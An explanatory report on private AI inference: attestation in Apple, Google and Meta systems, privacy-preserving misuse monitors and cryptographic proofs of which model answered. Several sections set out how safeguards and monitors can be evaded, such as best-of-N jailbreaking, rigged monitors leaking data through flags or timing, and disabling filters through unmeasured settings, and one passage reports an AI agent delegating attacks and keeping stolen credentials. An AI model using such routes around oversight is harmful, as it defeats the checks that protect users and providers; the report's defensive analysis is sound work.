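In June 2026 Apple began extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, on Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps control of the software and maintains a ledger of all Google hardware in the fleet. For components that could leak user data, attestation must rely on at least two independent vendors. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, report that Apple and Google built an open-source version of the software that runs underneath the virtual machines, so that outsiders can inspect it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

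The ledger should make a key stolen from another server useless, and the second vendor should help if one vendor's keys leak. Both measures may help less against an attack like DDRop, in which every chip is genuine but the processor receives old data. The arrangement also divides power between Google, which has the machines, and Apple, which decides what runs on them.

Google's system, Private AI Compute, handles some Pixel phone features, such as timely suggestions and summaries of recordings. In the 2025 version, the phone has a public key, and a Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts data for a server only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, the system that assigns work across Google's network. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation. Customers therefore have to take Google's word that the check took place. Google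 planned to allow outside inspection of the attestations in later releases, according to its *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025).

NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing this system. It rated the most notable problems as low risk, including a timing weakness that might reveal who had sent a request. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, and that data could be exposed only if Google decided to do so "as a whole organization". They regard that power as unavoidable, because Google also designs the AI chips and could build a leak into them. The review should therefore reassure users who mainly fear a dishonest administrator much more than users who fear Google itself.

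Meta's design gives other companies more of the work. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes how a relay hides the user's address and how the phone checks the server's measurement against a third-party ledger. According to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), Cloudflare keeps the ledger and Fastly runs the relay. Meta would need Cloudflare's help to conceal an entry.

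The reviews of Meta's system found more issues than the review of Google's did. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from 12 weeks of work. Eight were of high severity, including one that might have let an old attestation report pass for a new one. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says that several of the flaws compromised WhatsApp's privacy model and that Meta has patched them. Its main lesson is that any unmeasured input can give attackers a way in. Trail of Bits did the audit before launch, so the count reflects the timing as much as the quality of the design. heise online's *Writing Help* puts the total across both audits of Meta's system at 49 issues.

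Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles and security risks for a service in which only servers that prove they are trustworthy can read customers' data. The same technology would protect Anthropic's model weights from theft, which gives the company its own reason to build it. The accompanying announcement, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, describes this as technology the company is researching and building, so customers have nothing to check yet.

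Businesses can already find smaller offerings, such as Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted, which runs AI models inside a protected virtual machine, according to the company's documentation. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that a separate Intel service appraises the machine's evidence, so a customer can look at the result before sending any data. This means a company other than the AI provider does the appraisal, though Intel may also have made the processor.

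### Reading, storing and training

"Your data is private" can mean that nobody at the provider reads it, that nobody keeps it, or that nobody trains a model on it. These are separate promises. A provider could store every prompt for a month and never train on any of them. It could also train a model on the prompts inside a protected machine and then delete them. No employee would have read the prompts and no copy would remain, but the new weights might still contain traces of them.

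Attestation is best suited to the promise not to read customers' prompts. If only approved software can use the decryption key, and that software gives employees no access to the data it processes, they can't read the prompts unless they defeat the hardware or find a flaw. Someone still has to confirm that the software provides no such access.

Checking the promise not to store data requires a more thorough reading of the code, because copies can escape unintentionally. When a program crashes, for example, the system often saves the contents of its memory to a file for engineers to study. Google told NCC Group that it had turned this off. The reviewers did not have permission to test it themselves, so Google showed them over a shared screen that deliberate crashes left no such file. They also had to rely on Google's assurance that error messages would never contain private data.

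Google's Private AI Compute used to erase everything at the end of a task, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that Google intends to add lasting storage so that an assistant can remember earlier conversations. The data would stay encrypted on Google's servers, with the keys only on users' devices, and a protected machine would decrypt it briefly when needed. Google says it could not read the stored data, but that promise would not be enough for a customer who wants nothing kept.

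Attestation can support a promise not to train on customer data only indirectly. If no prompt leaves the protected machines and the software there does no training, the provider has nothing to train on. Apple goes further than most by stating that its servers use the data only to carry out the user's request. Google allows some learning from use, through software that combines many people's data in protected machines and is supposed to release only anonymous statistics. This is very different from training a model on someone's contract, but it shows that a company can learn from data without reading it.

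The contract between customer and provider has to cover everything outside the attested software. If the partner pastes the same text into an ordinary chatbot, or a model sends part of it to an outside search service, attestation of the original server doesn't limit what happens to that copy. With an ordinary AI service, all three promises depend on the contract and whatever audits the provider allows, though a contract, unlike an attestation, can at least provide for damages.

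### Who does the checking

Hardly any users will read an attestation. The phone checks it automatically, but Apple wrote the phone's software as well as the server's, and a later update could weaken the check. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, expect most casual users of attested AI agents to trust the community's judgment of the code. A public log makes that trust more reasonable, because if everyone's phone accepts the same listed versions, a problem found by one competent researcher is found for all users. The log is much less useful if researchers have little to inspect.

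Closed code is harder to check. If a program is unpublished, the law firm can use its fingerprint to confirm that it hasn't changed since yesterday, but not to find out what it does. Publishing the finished program lets experts reverse-engineer it, and publishing the source code makes their job much easier, provided they can rebuild the program and get the same fingerprint. Trail of Bits found that outsiders could not rebuild the images of Meta's virtual machines and get matching fingerprints. Google has become more open. Pogorelec reports that by September 2026 it had published a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, and that devices will be able to verify the software before sending data.

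A company that wants to keep its code secret can show it to an auditor instead of publishing it, but an audit covers only particular versions and parts. NCC Group's review of Google left out the AMD-based computing platform, and the reviewers could not confirm that user data reached only the three programs Google had named. A new release changes the fingerprint, and the change appears in the log, but the old audit does not cover the new code. The hardware is even harder to examine. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong post, describes trying to reverse-engineer Nvidia's confidential computing and running into a lack of public documentation.

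Some information leaks even when everything works. Anderson and colleagues noted that Google's system did not pad messages to a standard size, so an eavesdropper could infer the length of a request and its answer. Cohere's *Security Model* lists timing, message sizes and the choice of model among the things an observer may still see. An eavesdropper can also record encrypted traffic now and try to decrypt it later, a risk that Trail of Bits raised about Meta's system. These recordings remain even if the provider deletes its own data.

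In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing AI models in use and found that fifteen already had a basis in commercial technology. But their readiness depends on the operator cooperating, and Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against an operator with a state's resources. Private inference similarly lets an honest company limit what it can do with customers' data and show them that it has, but it is weaker evidence about a company that has decided to cheat.

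Most interfaces to frontier models currently give customers no attestation to check. The LessWrong post's author sees about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027, and argues that a provider unable to read its users' queries could not hand them over under a subpoena. A court might still try to order a change to the software, but with a public log of software versions, the altered version would have to be listed. Until these private clouds are available, a law firm that insists on one of those companies' best models will probably have to rely on its contract.

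## What developers can check about customers without reading their data

Customers make promises too. The law firm has agreed to its provider's rules of use, which typically forbid activities such as writing malware or designing weapons. Private inference makes that promise harder to check because it prevents the provider's staff from reading the prompts. Even without private inference, the firm may have a legal duty to keep its clients' papers from them.

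Many large customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider screens each request automatically and then discards it. This works badly when misuse is spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a forbidden request, hundreds of times if necessary, until one version gets past the safeguards. If each version had a 0.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 300 would have a 78% chance of at least one success, and a filter that keeps no records could not connect the last attempt with the 299 before it. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

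In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. A small group of approved reviewers could read flagged conversations, using tools that blocked copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that many customers, especially in regulated industries, still found these terms difficult, and announced an alternative. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Both companies want software to look for patterns across requests without letting their employees see any of the text.

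### A monitor that both sides have inspected

In the strongest version of this idea, the provider and the law firm agree on a monitoring program. Both read its source code, build it and note the digest. The provider runs the program in an attested environment, and the firm's software releases the decryption key only if the attestation matches that digest. The monitor reads every prompt and answer, and keeps an encrypted record to compare requests made weeks apart. At midnight it outputs only a yes-or-no flag for each account.

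In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that attestation and related tools can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali also lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the difficulties.

The commercial systems follow part of this plan. OpenAI's system gives the customer the full alert and shows OpenAI only its category and severity. Anthropic's, in public beta since November, analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as offensive cyber work or stolen credentials. It produces a case file for the customer that contains no prompts or responses, according to Pogorelec. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves.

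Neither company's announcement mentions attestation, so customers have to trust that only automated systems read their data. Ansari found no documented confidential inference at either company, and attributed this to product decisions rather than missing technology. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images flagged as such for manual review even under zero retention.

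A flag's usefulness depends on who receives it. A flag sent to the customer can expose someone using stolen credentials or an employee breaking the rules, but it would achieve little if the customer's management were behind the misuse. OpenAI's signal is more useful in that case because OpenAI can act on it.

A dishonest customer that stores its own records could also delete or edit them before the monitor reads them. The monitor could keep a hash of each message as it passes and later check the stored copy against that hash, though neither announcement discusses this.

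### How much a flag reveals

An output that can take n different values carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a yes-or-no flag carries at most 1 bit. English text is predictable enough that it holds only about 1 bit per character, very roughly. A 10,000-word contract has about 60,000 characters and therefore holds roughly 60,000 bits.

| Output for one account in one day | Approximate maximum |
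|---|---|
| A yes or a no, at a fixed time | 1 bit |
| No alert, or one of 8 categories at one of 4 severities | 5 bits |
| A yes at any second of the day, or none | 16 bits |
| A written explanation of 100 words | 600 bits |
| The contract itself | 60,000 bits |

A monitor rigged to leak the contract through its daily flag would take 60,000 days, or about 164 years. The flag has to be released at a fixed time because a rigged monitor could otherwise encode information in the timing. If the firm has 500 accounts and each gets its own flag, a rigged monitor could leak the contract in 120 days.

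Even one bit can do harm, because it can reveal whether a firm is working on a takeover of a particular company. The bound limits only how much information gets out, so the firm also needs to know what the flag means.

If a monitor explains its findings in words, it is harder to limit how much private data it can reveal. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes running a language model on private data inside attested hardware, after training it not to repeat sensitive inputs. In tests, the model leaked a negligible amount, and its scores on other tasks fell by less than 6 percentage points. These results are encouraging, but they only show how the model behaved in tests, whereas restricting a program's output to "yes" or "no" limits what it can reveal whatever the prompt.

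### Proving that a guardrail ran

Jin and colleagues built Proof-of-Guardrail to deal with a related problem. Many companies build AI agents on somebody else's model and advertise a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's inputs and outputs. Users can't tell whether the guardrail is running.

The developer puts an open-source guardrail and its settings inside a wrapper program, which runs in a TEE on Amazon's cloud. The hardware measures the wrapper before the developer's own agent is loaded, so the agent can stay secret. For each prompt x and response r, the TEE signs a report that contains the wrapper's measurement and

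d = Hash(x, r)

The user compares the measurement with the published program and recalculates d from the conversation. When Jin and colleagues simulated cheating, these checks caught all 10 attempts that changed a line of the guardrail, all 100 that changed a byte of the attestation and all 100 that changed the response.

Running in the TEE made the guardrail and the agent's responses 25 to 38% slower. Signing each report took another tenth of a second, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the TEE needs a larger machine to hold the whole guardrail runtime in memory. People chatting with a bot would probably tolerate the delay. But the models ran on outside services, so these figures don't include the added time or expense of protecting a model.

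A model provider could ask its business customers for the same proof before letting them deploy an agent. The proof would show that the required guardrail had screened a response, without revealing the customer's agent. The conversation would not be private, though, because Jin and colleagues' design lets the agent's developer see prompts and responses.

Jin and colleagues also warn against treating the proof as evidence that an agent is safe. The guardrail makes mistakes, and a malicious developer can study the published code to learn how to get around it. A financial news agent, for example, could mislead its users and still present a valid proof. A flaw in the wrapper might also let the agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail, so the researchers suggest allowing only agents that consist of prompts, with no executable code.

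### What false alarms mean for an honest customer

Llama Guard 3, an open safety classifier and one of the guardrails in those tests, missed 46% of the unsafe messages and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones. If a single alarm were enough to raise the daily flag, an account that sent 20 safe messages a day would be flagged on about 90% of days.

About 59% of its alarms were correct, but the published rates imply that nearly a quarter of the test messages were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe, which may still be high for a law firm, fewer than 5% of the alarms would be correct.

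A monitor that compares many messages before raising a flag should do much better. Suppose it wrongly flags an honest account with probability f on any given day. Over n days, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 0.1%, an honest account has a 31% chance of a false flag within a year, and the firm with 500 accounts can expect one every two days. To lower the yearly chance for one account to 1%, the monitor could falsely flag it on only about one day in 36,000. The formula treats each day as independent, which understates the risk for some customers. For example, a company that tests other firms' security may be flagged repeatedly because its honest work looks like an attack.

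The harm a false flag does depends on the response to it. An analyst at the firm can clear one in a few minutes, but a suspended account could halt a day's work. In serious cases a provider may go to the police. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for the number of referrals, so outsiders can't tell how often its suspicions were justified.

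OpenAI plans to let customers investigate alerts in their own records and choose what to share in an appeal. The provider would then need to check that the customer had shared the flagged conversation. The monitor could hash the flagged messages together with a secret random number, give the number only to the customer, and attach the hash to the flag as a commitment. In an appeal, the customer could reveal the messages and the number, and the provider could check them against the hash.

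### When the software keeps changing

In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that privacy and the prevention of misuse are compatible if auditors check how a service handles data instead of reading the data. Every request would have to pass through the agreed filters, and the hardware would attest to the software that enforces this. A second private system could judge the flagged cases. Gloria Z wrote the post during a fellowship with the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but it does not necessarily represent the institute's views.

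The operator could switch a filter off through a setting that the hardware does not measure, without changing the program's digest. Trail of Bits found this kind of gap in Meta's system. The operator could also start a second virtual machine on the same server with no monitor in it. A provider that wants to catch misuse has little reason to do that, but a regulator or a rival relying on the monitor would have to rule it out.

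Frequent changes make this harder to maintain. When a vendor patches a security hole in its firmware, verifiers should immediately stop trusting machines that run the old version. Each new release of the monitored software also needs a new reference digest, which outsiders can reproduce only if every library and tool is fixed to a particular version. AI companies release models often, and the code that runs them is complex and usually closed. Gloria Z expects people to tire of the procedure and neglect updates or ignore revoked keys, and would look for those lapses first if attacking the system.

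NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's system. If a provider released new software every two weeks and each release needed as much review, the work would take 2,600 person-days a year, or about 12 people working full time. Reviewing only the changes would take much less, but the reviewers would have to be sure that a small change couldn't disable the monitor. Keeping the monitor small, separate from the model, and rarely changed would make this easier.

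### Who controls the rules

If the developer publishes the monitor, an attacker can run a copy, test hundreds of versions of a prompt without anyone noticing, and send only one that passes. Keeping the monitor secret avoids this, but then the customer can't tell what it flags.

A compromise is to publish the wrapper that controls the output and keep the classifier inside it secret. The firm could then confirm that only one bit leaves each day, and a published hash of the classifier would show whether it had changed. Gloria Z thinks keeping models secret may weaken an audit only a little, since they are just numbers in a calculation. She also thinks auditors may struggle to judge software when they can see only part of it.

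Sampling makes a published monitor harder to evade. Suppose a slower, more thorough check examines a random 5% of sessions, and the attested software picks them so that neither side can influence the choice. If an attack needs 40 sessions, there is an 87% chance that the check examines at least one of them. A single harmful request would escape the thorough check 95% of the time, so the ordinary filter still has to catch such requests. Sampling also doesn't help if the attacker has learned to fool the thorough check.

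The list of forbidden uses can also grow without the customer noticing. The flag might mean "possible biological weapon" this year and also cover "may be training a competing model" next year, while still being one bit. To prevent this, the provider could commit to its rules by putting their hash in a public log, and the monitor could reject any rules logged less than, say, 30 days ago. Urgent rules could take effect at once but expire after a week unless a reviewer approved them.

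This is easier when the rules are separate from the classifier. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an open-weight model that applies a written policy, so the parties could hash the policy by itself and a lawyer could read any changes to it. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can be more accurate than this model, and that the model can be slow and expensive to run.

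If the monitor's rules are secret, a log can show customers that the rules changed but not how. Somebody the customer trusts would have to read each new version and sign its hash. OpenAI took a step towards outside review in November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that would evaluate its safeguards and monitoring systems, among other things. An occasional reviewer could miss a rule that the provider adds a week later, so the monitor would have to refuse to load unsigned rules. With enough notice, a customer who objected to a new rule could leave before it took effect, if a comparable model without that rule was available elsewhere.

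## Proving which model produced an answer

The law firm also worried that its provider might hand the work to a smaller, cheaper model. In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues give cost as the motive. If the cheaper model needs a tenth of the computation, a provider that uses it for one request in five saves 18% of its computing bill. *NANOZK*, which proposes another proof system, lists two subtler tricks. A provider could store the weights with far fewer digits than the customer expects (aggressive quantization) or return a stored answer instead of computing a new one.

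Someone other than the company that made the model may be responsible for a substituted or altered answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services, which pass customers' requests on to various models and could secretly swap one for another. An attacker who had broken into a server could also alter the text on its way out. Anthropic considers it unreliable to judge from the output alone which model produced an answer, even when the answer is good.

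Attestation can show which model produced an answer and adds little computation, but the customer has to trust the chip maker and whoever can open the server. Cryptographic proofs remove the need for that trust but require a very large amount of computation. Statistical checks require much less, but leave a dishonest provider some room to cheat.

### How a proof of inference works

The provider first publishes a commitment c to the model's weights w. When a customer sends a prompt x and receives an answer y, the provider proves that it knows weights for which

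Commit(w) = c and M(w, x) = y

M is the public procedure for running the model. The customer's software has c, x, y and the proof, but never sees w.

A proof system of this kind needs three properties. Completeness means an honest provider can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means a provider making a false claim has only a negligible chance of producing one. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing about the weights except that the claim is true. For practical use, the proof should also be succinct, so that checking it takes much less work than running the model. Cryptographers call a proof with all these properties a zkSNARK if the provider can send it as a single file, without having to answer questions from the person checking it.

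It may seem odd that anyone can check a calculation without repeating it. Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's arithmetic, shows how. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C. The customer picks a random list of numbers r and checks whether

A(Br) = Cr

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If r is (1, 2), both sides equal (63, 143). If the provider changes the 50 to 51, the right side becomes (63, 145) and the check fails. With matrices of 5,000 rows and columns, computing C in full takes 125 billion multiplications of two numbers, while the check takes 75 million. A wrong C passes only if the error multiplied by r is zero, which is very unlikely when the entries of r are chosen at random from a large range.

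The customer can't do this directly with a secret model, because A would contain the weights. Many proof systems therefore turn the weights and the intermediate results into polynomials. The provider commits to the polynomials and reveals their values at a few random points, adding randomness to hide the weights. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d points, so if the random point comes from a set of p numbers, a false claim passes one check with probability at most d/p. With a degree of one million and 2¹²⁸ possible points, that is about 3 × 10⁻³³.

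The provider must not be able to predict the points. To avoid exchanging messages with every customer, it hashes everything it has committed to so far and uses the hash to pick the points. If it changes a commitment to suit the points, the points change too.

### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it built with EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026) is a detailed Chinese-language account of the technical report and describes how FlashProve works.

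The provider spends about 39 minutes encoding the weights and computing the commitment. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that this setup covers about 16 million requests, enough to keep one GPU busy with proofs for almost five years. Each customer downloads about 6.5 MB once.

The provider answers each request immediately. Separate hardware later recomputes the answer from a complete record of the request, logs each multiplication, rounding and non-linear function, and builds the proof.

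Maverick's mixture-of-experts design helps reduce the work of proving. Many of its layers contain groups of weights called experts. In each of these layers, a small router picks one of 128 experts for each token, and one shared expert always runs, so only about 17 billion parameters are active for any token. FlashProve proves the work of the experts that ran and shows that the router chose correctly, without revealing its choice. The 232 GB of weights are stored in the server's ordinary memory and pass through the GPU in segments, so one 80 GB GPU is enough. Requests in the same batch also share part of the work of checking the weights.

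| Measurement on one H100 GPU and 24 processor cores | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving one request alone | About 58 seconds |
| Proving 24 requests together | About 223 seconds, or 9 seconds each |
| Speed with 24 requests | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of each proof | About 19 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| GPU time compared with ordinary inference | 72 times, or 94 times against the busiest ordinary server tested |

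Larger batches help only a little. Razzaq reports about 123 tokens a second with 64 requests, but the code's guide lists that setting as unreliable on 80 GB cards.

The 110 tokens a second include the customer's prompt. When the team checked every token of the replies, FlashProve covered about 39 reply tokens a second. 孙 explains that the figures of 72 and 94 are comparisons with prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one after another, so writing usually takes more GPU time per token. The overhead is probably lower when compared with the whole job of reading a prompt and writing a long answer.

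### What one proof covers

In the main test, each proof covered only the first token of the answer. It established that the committed model gave this token the highest score of all possible next tokens. Checking every token of the answer took no measurable extra time, so a provider can prove a whole answer if it is short. The prompt and answer together can be at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 770 English words. The law firm's 10,000-word contract would take about 13,000 tokens, so FlashProve can't yet prove a summary of it.

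The arithmetic is also restricted. Proof systems work naturally with whole numbers, but AI services normally use floating-point numbers, the computer's version of scientific notation. The team converted a public version of Maverick with 4-bit weights into a model that calculates with integers. If a provider served the floating-point version, it would sometimes pick a different token from the integer model, and some honest answers would fail the check. To avoid this, the provider has to serve the integer model to its customers.

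Many services choose each token at random from the likely ones, which makes answers more varied. To prove that it generated such an answer correctly, a provider would also have to show that it hadn't chosen the random numbers to suit itself. Otherwise, it could run the genuine model hundreds of times and send the answer it liked best. The provider could, for example, derive the random numbers from a number it had committed to in advance.

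The customer's software also needs the exact input. Providers often put their own instructions in front of a customer's prompt, and would have to disclose them or find a way to prove the answer without doing so. The provider also has to keep a record of the request until the proof is ready, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to delete everything immediately. Proving only a random sample of answers would reduce the number of records to keep, but the provider would still have to hold every request until it knew which ones were in the sample.

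Because the proof comes after the answer, the firm might act on a doctored summary before learning that anything was wrong. If an attacker had used the answer to leak information, the failed proof would come too late to prevent the leak. A provider could withhold every answer until its proof was ready, but then even a short answer would take most of a minute.

The code could contain mistakes. According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), Claude helped to build the system, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two programs for checking proofs. The slow one, written in Lean, accepts only statements that the soundness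 theorem covers. The fast one, written in C++, agreed with it on every test proof. But Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so somebody still has to compare them by hand. A mistake in the program that creates proofs could leak the weights, but it matters less for soundness because a customer relies only on the program that checks them.

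Even a perfect proof establishes only where an answer came from. If the genuine model misreads a contract, the proof for its wrong summary will still pass. Anthropic suggests that a developer could prove that a model had used at least a million tokens examining a piece of code without finding a flaw. At 39 tokens a second, one GPU could produce that proof in about seven hours, if the work fitted into such short requests. But a careless model could use a million tokens and still miss a flaw, so the proof would not establish that the code is safe.

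Rival developers would get less from FlashProve than customers do. It could show that a set of chips had done the inference work their owner declared, but as 孙 points out, it can't rule out training at the same time. Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

### How other proof systems compare

VerInf, an earlier open-source system, also produced a proof for Maverick. It took about 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens and 17.7 hours to check the 93.6 GB proof. The proving time is hard to compare with FlashProve's 58 seconds because the tasks differed and VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine with far less computing power than an H100. Proof size depends much less on the machine, and VerInf's proof was about 5,000 times larger than FlashProve's and bigger than most customers would download to check one answer.

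The startup Attestable announced its own system and $20 million in funding in August 2026. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* reports that the system handles up to 16,000 tokens, which would be enough for the firm's contract and a summary. It too uses integers for its matrix multiplications, and Attestable calls both limits temporary. The larger window is promising, but Attestable labels its measurements on a single H100 as alpha results, so the speed may not be typical of a finished product.

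Other researchers have focused on dividing up the work. *NANOZK* proves each layer of a model separately, with a constant-size proof for each. These proofs must then be linked so that each layer's output is the next layer's input. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses recursion, in which one proof establishes that earlier proofs were valid, so the customer receives a proof whose size stays the same as the computation grows. The paper applies this to a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek.

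Proof systems are improving quickly. In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues wrote in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing systems took hundreds of seconds to prove one query to a model with billions of parameters. By November, FlashProve needed less than a minute for a model with 400 billion parameters, although only 17 billion were active for each token. After a further tenfold improvement, proofs would still cost 7 to 9 times as much as the inference they check.

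### Proving a random sample

A provider doesn't have to prove every answer. Suppose it proves a random 0.1% of them at 72 to 94 times the usual cost. The extra GPU time is then

0.001 × 72 = 7.2% to 0.001 × 94 = 9.4%

Proving 1% would add 72 to 94%, which few providers would accept.

If the provider substitutes a cheap model for a share s of requests, and a share q of all requests needs a proof, the chance of catching at least one substitution among N requests is

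1 − (1 − qs)ᴺ

If the law firm sends 10,000 requests a day and the provider cheats on 10% of them, then with q at 0.1% the firm has about a 63% chance of catching the provider on the first day and more than a 99% chance within five days. At the same rates, a customer working alone who sends 5,000 requests a year has about a 39% chance of catching the provider that year. That is above the 20% threshold in the earlier deterrence example, and customers who pool their results will do much better.

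A provider that knows which requests will need proof can run the genuine model for those and the cheaper one for the rest. It should therefore sign a hash of each answer before anyone draws the sample, and the draw should depend on a random number the provider doesn't control. A missing proof also has to count against the provider, because otherwise a dishonest provider could claim to have lost the file whenever the draw picked a substituted answer.

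### Fingerprints from inside the model

Another method needs less computation. It uses a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes a token. A different model, or the same model with a different prompt, produces different activations, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses them as a fingerprint.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the last layer's activations for 32 tokens take up about 262 KB. TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest values and their positions, and encodes them as a 258-byte polynomial that serves as a fingerprint. The fingerprints for a 1,000-token answer total about 8 KB, less than a two-thousandth the size of a FlashProve proof. Anyone with the weights can check them by running the model over the prompt and finished answer and comparing the activations. This can be up to 100 times faster than the original inference,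 because the model reads the whole text at once instead of generating it one token at a time.

In the team's experiments, *TOPLOC* detected changes to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision with 100% accuracy and raised no false alarms. It also worked when the provider and the verifier used different GPU types. This is a strong result for the substitutions the team tried, but even 1,000 error-free trials are compatible with an error rate of 0.3%, and a provider that knows the method can look for a substitution that nobody has tested.

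A provider could cheat by having a cheaper model write the answer and then running the genuine model over the finished text. The fingerprint would be correct because the genuine model did process those words. The provider would still save money, since processing existing text costs less than generating it. A verifier can counter this by also checking whether the genuine model would have been likely to choose those words. FlashProve does this by requiring each token to be the genuine model's top-scoring choice.

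The verifier also needs the weights. Anyone can check the answers of an open model, and *VeriLLM* (2025) assigns this check to other computers in a decentralised network, where customers have no single provider to trust. A company with a secret model would have to let an auditor rerun it, or run the check on a machine with attestation. The auditor could check a small random sample of answers, as with the proofs, using a tiny fraction of the computation that the proofs require.

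*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) builds on a system that hides the customer's prompt by splitting the computation among several machines, so that no single machine has access to all of it. The method uses that secrecy to check the answer too, with a fingerprint of the logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token. For one pass through the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B, it was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method in the comparison. Its guarantees are weaker, and computing on hidden data is slow, so it makes most sense for customers who already need that kind of privacy.

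### Opening parts of a committed trace

A provider can also commit to the full record of a computation, called its trace, and let the customer check random pieces. The provider puts every intermediate result into a Merkle tree, the structure used in public logs like Apple's, and sends the customer the hash at the top. The customer then picks entries at random. For each one, the provider reveals the entry, the numbers used to compute it, and the hashes that link them to the top. The customer recomputes the entry from those numbers and checks that it matches the one revealed.

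If a share f of the steps is wrong, k random openings miss all of them with probability

(1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the steps are wrong, opening 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong step. A provider that ran a different model throughout would get nearly every step wrong, because the revealed weights have to match its earlier commitment.

A more careful cheat would compute everything correctly and change only the last step, where the model picks a word. If the trace has 10 million steps, opening 300 at random would find the false one about once in 33,000 attempts. The customer should therefore always inspect the final steps and work backwards along random paths. Even so, a small error in the middle may go undetected, since every later step can be correct.

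Opening a step also reveals the weights used in it. If each opening revealed 5,000 weights, a check with 300 openings would reveal 1.5 million, a negligible part of a model with 400 billion weights. But customers who combined the results of a few hundred thousand such checks could collect much of the model. A provider would want to have an auditor or an attested program do the inspecting, or to limit the number of checks.

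### Why honest runs disagree

Fingerprints and reruns have to allow for the fact that two honest runs of the same model often give slightly different numbers. The reason is rounding. A common floating-point format keeps only about seven significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the 1 is too small to change the large number. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of small processors, and the way it splits them can depend on the type of GPU, the software version and how many other customers' requests it is handling. Most of the resulting differences are tiny. But if two possible next words have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and after that the two answers may have little in common.

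Hashes of two such runs would not match, so the verifier has to set a tolerance instead, and a dishonest provider can make any change that stays within it.

Suppose that when a verifier reruns the promised model, the result disagrees with the recorded token at 1% of positions if the provider used that model, and at 3% if it used a compressed version. In a sample of 1,000 positions, the verifier would expect about 10 disagreements from an honest provider and 30 from one that used the compressed model. If it accepts up to 20, it wrongly fails an honest provider less than 0.2% of the time and misses the compressed model about 3% of the time. But if the provider uses the compressed model for only a tenth of its answers, and the verifier samples 1,000 positions from all of them, the expected number of disagreements is 12 and the provider passes about 99% of the time.

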